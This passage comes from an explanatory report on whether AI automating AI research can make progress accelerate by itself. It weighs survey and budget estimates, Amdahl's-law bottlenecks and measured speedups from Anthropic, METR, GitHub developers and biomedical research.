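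No company publishes that share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that AI labour is becoming a much larger part of research. The rate at which capability replaces AI labour comes from a 2023 study, so the budget calculation is only a rough check. It nevertheless suggests, as the survey does, that the loop is still below the threshold but getting stronger.

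### Why the two results can both be right

Tadepalli's main estimates imply that AI progress would eventually accelerate by itself, while Cunningham and his co-authors find that it doesn't do so now. But Tadepalli asks where the trends lead once AI does nearly all the research, and the 9% figure describes a period when people still did much of it.

Even if both of Tadepalli's conditions hold, the loop can be weak at first. Suppose AI can do most tasks but supplies only as much labour as the staff, so the company has 1 unit of human labour and 1 of AI labour. Doubling cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, which raises total labour from 2 units to 3.1. This is a 55% increase, well short of the doubling needed. If AI instead supplies 20 times as much labour as the staff, the same improvement raises total labour from 21 units to 43, slightly more than double. Human labour doesn't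 grow in either case, so total labour grows faster when humans supply a smaller share of it.

A weak loop today is therefore poor evidence that acceleration will never come. Passing 15% per point for one generation of AI also wouldn't prove that progress will keep accelerating, because the loop can weaken again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

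One cause of growth spurts is Amdahl's law, which also applies to the computing an AI system uses. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI researchers can improve only one. Even if they eliminate all the computing that process uses, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress speeds up while they work on that process and slows once the other uses most of the computing. AI is likely to produce such spurts because it improves what is easy to test much faster than what is hard to test.

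### Faster automation and more money

The analysis so far assumes that computing power stays fixed. But better AI also brings in revenue, and companies spend much of it on chips and data. By the survey-based estimate, the loop through research alone returns about 56% of what goes into it. If the loops through revenue returned another 44% or more, progress could keep accelerating, even though research alone wouldn't sustain it. This wouldn't be self-sustaining acceleration in the sense used here, because computing power would be growing. It would also be slower, since data centres and chip factories take years to build.

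Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study an economy in which progress in one field of research helps others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, technology and output become infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

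That simulation assumes there are no human-only tasks left in software research, so it can't show whether such tasks would prevent an explosion. Davidson and colleagues deal with hard tasks separately and find that bottlenecks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's condition that $h$ has to fall fast enough, but neither result shows that automation will advance that fast.

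Chan and colleagues, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed this evidence in September 2026. They call it indirect, and conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. They also acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much those tasks will slow progress. Their assessment isn't fully independent, since Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers.

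Their own estimate of the speed of an explosion also assumes full automation. They take returns between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research, which would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. The uncertainty is large, and the likely range for two of the three fields extends below one. The returns may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power grew quickly.

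Even a small amount of human-only work would invalidate this calculation. To make progress ten times faster, the effective research workforce has to grow several hundredfold. But if people still had to do 1% of the original work and nothing could replace it, research input could never exceed 100 times what people produce alone. That share, $h$, would therefore have to keep falling during that year and a half, from 1% to about 0.2% or less.

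Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much hard-to-automate tasks slow their research. They also ask for figures on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. These figures would replace the rough budget calculation with a measurement.

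## Measured speedups, from single tasks to whole projects

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic published four figures for how much AI speeds up its work. Claude made a piece of code run 52 times faster, engineers merged 8 times as much code, staff thought they produced 4 times as much, and the company's AI improved less than twice as fast as it would have without AI's help. All four can be true because they measure different things. The speedup also shrinks in software and biomedicine as the measure gets closer to a finished product. Human bottlenecks would cause this, but so would a shortage of computing power, slow experiments, or extra work that isn't worth much.

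### Single tasks

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

The 52 describes the finished code, so it isn't the task speedup, $s$. The test doesn't show how long a person would take to match it. Anthropic also warns against reading the 52 as a real-world training speedup, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Even a real training speedup would save computing time rather than human time.

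Some of Anthropic's other examples are closer to $s$. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours. The company says this would normally take two to three days, which is a task speedup of 8 to 12, assuming eight-hour days. The example shows that people no longer have to do this task, but not how much of research consists of similar tasks. Anthropic also presumably chose a favorable example.

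A company's choice of test cases can greatly change the result. Anthropic found that its best model chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time in 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure therefore shows that AI can often catch a researcher's mistake, but it is poor evidence that AI can take over choosing the next step.

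### Code per engineer

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated files, as well as some of Claude's code that its records miss. If people had written the whole remainder, they would have been writing up to 60% more code by hand than before they had coding agents, because the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and 20% of 8 is 1.6.

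Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out by how much. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that they divide their time in the most productive way. If code output rises by a factor $M$ and coding took a share $b$ of the old working time, his simplest model gives:

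$$\text{researcher's speedup} = M^{b} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

By Amdahl's law, the speedup could be at most 2, because half the work takes as long as before. Kwa's figure is higher because this model sets $\sigma$ to 1, so plentiful code partly makes up for scarce thinking, writing and discussion. He then tried other values of $\sigma$.

| $\sigma$ | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's speedup |
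|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

At $\sigma = 0$, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, because they couldn't do enough of the other work to go with it. At $\sigma = 0.3$, coding would have to be 114 times faster and take up only 3.5% of their time, which Kwa finds implausible. He concludes that $\sigma$ is at least 0.5. There is little other evidence on $\sigma$, so this bound would be valuable if it held up.

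This estimate holds only if a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and Kwa lists several reasons why it might not be. AI may use more lines to do the same job. People also write code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool at METR that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. Coding with AI is also fun, so researchers may do more of it than is useful. If AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code the most, a researcher's speedup is then about 1.8 to 2.1.

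Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

### Timing developers with and without AI

A more direct method is to time people doing similar tasks with and without AI. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, choosing at random which tasks they could use AI for. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

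That result is now dated, as the AI systems were from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa also thinks the developers misjudged AI's effect partly because they were inexperienced with it. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust both surveys and line counts. For the ten developers Kwa could compare, each finished change had about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (the 95% range is 1.2 to 2.6). If AI slowed those ten as much as the rest, they wrote about 50% more lines per hour but took longer to finish each change.

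METR has since found such trials harder to run, because developers increasingly don't want to work without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of METR's technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. By this estimate, AI made the tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster.

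The estimate covers only the tasks that people chose to do with AI. If half of someone's work becomes 13 times faster and the other half stays the same, they get 1.9 times as much done. The AI judge could also be wrong about how long the work would have taken without AI, and nobody does the tasks without AI to check its estimates.

METR (2026) later surveyed people about speed and value separately, defining value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". According to Kwa, a wide range of engineers and researchers in the survey reported a gain of about 2x. This is consistent with the 2025 slowdown being over, but the figure is self-reported.

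### The fourfold estimate for Claude Mythos

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more output they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic's April system card for the model, a published assessment of its abilities and risks, reports a similar average for technical staff and wide variation in their answers.

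The question's wording should have excluded projects that people take on only because AI makes them easy. Still, Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because many employees may not have thought carefully about their answers. In a separate survey of 18 people, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Its reported weaknesses included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking its own work. These tasks are plausible human bottlenecks that an employee could easily overlook when remembering a day of fast coding.

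Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several possible meanings of "productivity". One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Another is how much faster everyone would have to do all their work, including meetings, to make up for losing AI.

The speedup on the tasks people do with AI can be much larger than the increase in the value of their output. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours on core work that would have taken 30 without AI, and 20 hours on extra tools that would have taken 200. Repeating the week without AI would take 230 hours, or 5.75 times as long. But she would never have built the tools by hand. If they are worth only as much as the core work she could have done with AI in those 20 hours, her 40 hours produced as much value as 60 hours without AI, or 1.5 times as much per hour.

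Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that the broader kind of speedup is about 1.55x. It wants Anthropic to survey employees who understand these definitions in detail, ideally through a third party.

### From faster people to faster progress

Even if everyone at Anthropic really worked four times faster, its AI wouldn't improve four times faster unless the company also had more computing power for experiments. Redwood Research uses this rough formula, where $L$ is the speedup of all human work and $C$ is the increase in computing power for experiments:

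$$\text{speedup of AI progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The last third is progress from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. If computing power is unchanged, AI progress is about 1.75 times faster with $L$ at 4, but only about 1.2 times faster with Redwood Research's guess of 1.55. The exponents are uncertain too. Redwood Research considers any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, with the rest for computing. Over that range, a fourfold speedup of labour makes progress 1.3 to 2.1 times faster.

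Anthropic also estimates that progress is less than twice as fast. It thinks doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, ten times the roughly fourfold gain its staff reported. Redwood Research's formula requires only about a 5.3-fold gain, and Redwood says the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8-fold. If the speed of progress is a simple power of productivity, Anthropic's figure implies that a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation, so outsiders can't tell why its figure is so much higher.

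In Redwood Research's formula, the whole drop from 4 to 1.75 comes from computing power, because $L$ already covers everything that people do, including the tasks only they can do. The gap between productivity and progress therefore isn't evidence that human work is the bottleneck, unless the 4 covers only the tasks that AI speeds up most.

Anthropic has also measured progress directly, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as they had before, depending on where the company split the trend. The estimate is imprecise because few benchmarks are hard enough to test the newest model.

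Progress can double for reasons other than AI. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and concluded that they had made the main advances without much help from AI. It keeps the details secret because they would help competitors. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is some evidence that human ideas are a bottleneck, though Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only the positive claims.

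Anthropic also argues, less convincingly, that any help from AI up to that point came from earlier models, so the trend is little evidence of what Mythos Preview will do. Redwood Research replies that if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause an even larger one.

Anthropic concluded in April that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of progress. In June it assessed a later model, Claude Mythos 5, and found that the model was still well below the company's human engineers at AI research and that its abilities were on the expected trend. The June finding is about the model's abilities and doesn't give an updated figure for how much AI speeds up the company, since a laboratory could gain a lot from a model that can't replace any of its staff.

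### From code to released software

Outside AI laboratories, researchers can track work closer to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with developers from the same week would have been misleading, because many who seem not to use AI use it privately.

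The table shows how much developers' activity increased after they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work unattended. A commit is a saved set of code changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Measure | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
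| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. To see how large a bottleneck this could mean, treat 2.8 as the task speedup, $s$, and 1.3 as the overall speedup, $S$. Solving Amdahl's formula for the share of work that AI left unchanged gives:

$$\frac{1/1.3 - 1/2.8}{1 - 1/2.8} \approx 0.64$$

If 64% of the work stayed at its old speed, even infinitely fast coding would produce only 1.56 times as many releases. The 64% is an illustration, not a measurement of the human-only share, $h$. Commit counts don't measure task speed, and other choices from the table give quite different results. Using lines of code for $s$ gives 76%, while using commits for $s$ and projects for $S$ gives 48%. The calculation also attributes the whole gap to work that AI didn't speed up, but there are other explanations.

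Much of the extra code may be worth little. Lines of code rose about six times as much as commits, so a typical commit became much longer, and some of those commits may do nothing to bring a release closer. Releases may also have become bigger. A developer who puts three times as many features into each monthly release gets three times as much done without increasing the number of releases.

Weak demand is another possible explanation, since developers who expect few users have less reason to finish what they start. Demirer and his co-authors looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps found almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell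 which.

The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it can measure quality only through indicators such as downloads and ratings. AI research code is mostly internal, so the 1.3 figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for an AI laboratory.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop from commits to releases to a series of human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort such as reviewing and coordinating. They estimate that $\sigma$ between the two is 0.25. If both inputs contribute equally to a stage, even an unlimited supply from the previous stage would raise its output by only 26%, assuming people don't shift time from writing code to reviewing it. If they could shift their time freely, Tadepalli's formula would put the limit at about 2.5 times the original output.

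An estimate of 0.25 conflicts with Kwa's minimum of 0.5, but both rely on counts of code, and worthless code would bias them in opposite directions. If only part of Anthropic's eightfold increase is useful, Kwa's minimum is too high. If only part of the extra code on GitHub is useful, a larger share of the useful code reaches releases than it seems, and 0.25 is too low. The true value could well lie between the two.

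The GitHub data also show that line counts can be badly misleading. From a 17.3-fold increase in lines, Kwa's simplest formula would predict that developers get 4.2 times as much done, but they published only 1.3 times as many releases. Anthropic's figures may be more reliable because they cover only code that the company accepted. However, the company that He and colleagues studied also accepted twice as much code per developer, while people carefully reviewed a smaller share of it.

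### Biomedical research

In August 2025, Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated that current AI could make biomedical research about twice as fast. They considered speedups of 100-fold for cognitive tasks and 25-fold for physical tasks possible with future AI. The table shows some of the published results behind these figures.

| Task | Time by usual methods | Time with AI or automation | Speedup |
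|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Wikipedia-style science article | 10–40 hours | 8 minutes | 75–300 |
| Comparing gene activity between samples | 10–12 hours | 5 minutes | 120–140 |
| Analysing measurements of cells | 10–20 minutes | 5 minutes | 2–4 |
| Running 688 chemistry experiments | about 344 days | 8 days | about 40 |
| Making a set of 20 compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 |
| Engineering a protein | 6–12 months | 6 months | 1–2 |

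The largest speedups are for computer tasks and exclude the time people spend checking the output. If an editor spent half an hour checking an article that used to take 10 hours to produce, the speedup would fall from 75x to about 16x.

The protein project shows how much of a physical project's time can be spent waiting. It took six months, including delays for shipping materials, which faster robots or a cleverer AI wouldn't have shortened. The researchers who ran it thought better planning could cut the total to two months, and continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks.

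Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a longer project, in which a company used AI to develop a drug for lung scarring. The company reported reaching a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, compared with the usual five or six years at least. This speedup of a little over three times is far below those for the best single tasks, and it comes from one company's account of a single successful project.

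The eight senior researchers who reviewed the estimates doubted large speedups for designing or running experiments, but found them plausible for writing, reviewing and publishing papers. The limits include the fixed time that biological processes take, scarce laboratory automation, data that can be hard to obtain, and the need for human oversight. All eight also thought scientists would be slow to adopt the new tools.

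Of these limits, only oversight is clearly work that only humans can do. Slow adoption reduces the task speedup, since a laboratory gains nothing from a tool it doesn't use. AI has improved a great deal since August 2025, so the experts' doubts about experimental design are less reliable today, but it hasn't shortened the time cells take to grow.

### Separating human limits from other limits

Two laboratories could both report that their staff work four times faster but their research goes only 1.5 times faster, for different reasons. In the first, finished results might wait three days for someone to read them while chips sit idle. In the second, approved experiments might wait three days for chips while staff have time to spare. Only the first laboratory would gain much from reducing the share of work that humans must do.

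A time record for each project could distinguish human limits from other limits. It would list the hours people spend on their own tasks and on checking AI's work, the hours work waits for a person, the hours it waits for computing power, and the hours experiments run. Anthropic's shortage of code reviewers is clearly a human limit. But its staff also have far more ideas than the company can pursue, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it lacks the people or the computing power to pursue them.

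Anthropic could also use the record to test Kwa's argument. In his model, $\sigma$ is close to 1 if the company's researchers still spend about as large a share of their time coding as before AI, and much lower if they have moved most of that time to other work. The company would also need a better measure of useful code, which it could perhaps get by having engineers rate a random sample of changes without knowing whether AI wrote them.

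A laboratory would also need an experiment, because time records can't show what would happen if a shortage disappeared. It could randomly give some teams twice the computing power, some twice the human working hours, some both and some neither, and compare how much finished research they produce. Redwood Research's formula predicts that doubling the computing power would speed up a team's research by about 37%, and doubling the human work by about 46%. If either one were a strict limit, increasing only the other would not speed up the research at all.

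The teams would need several months, and judges who didn't know which team had received what. The teams with both more people and more chips would be especially informative. If they ran more experiments but no single line of research moved faster, the remaining limit would be how long each experiment takes, which extra people and chips can do little to shorten.
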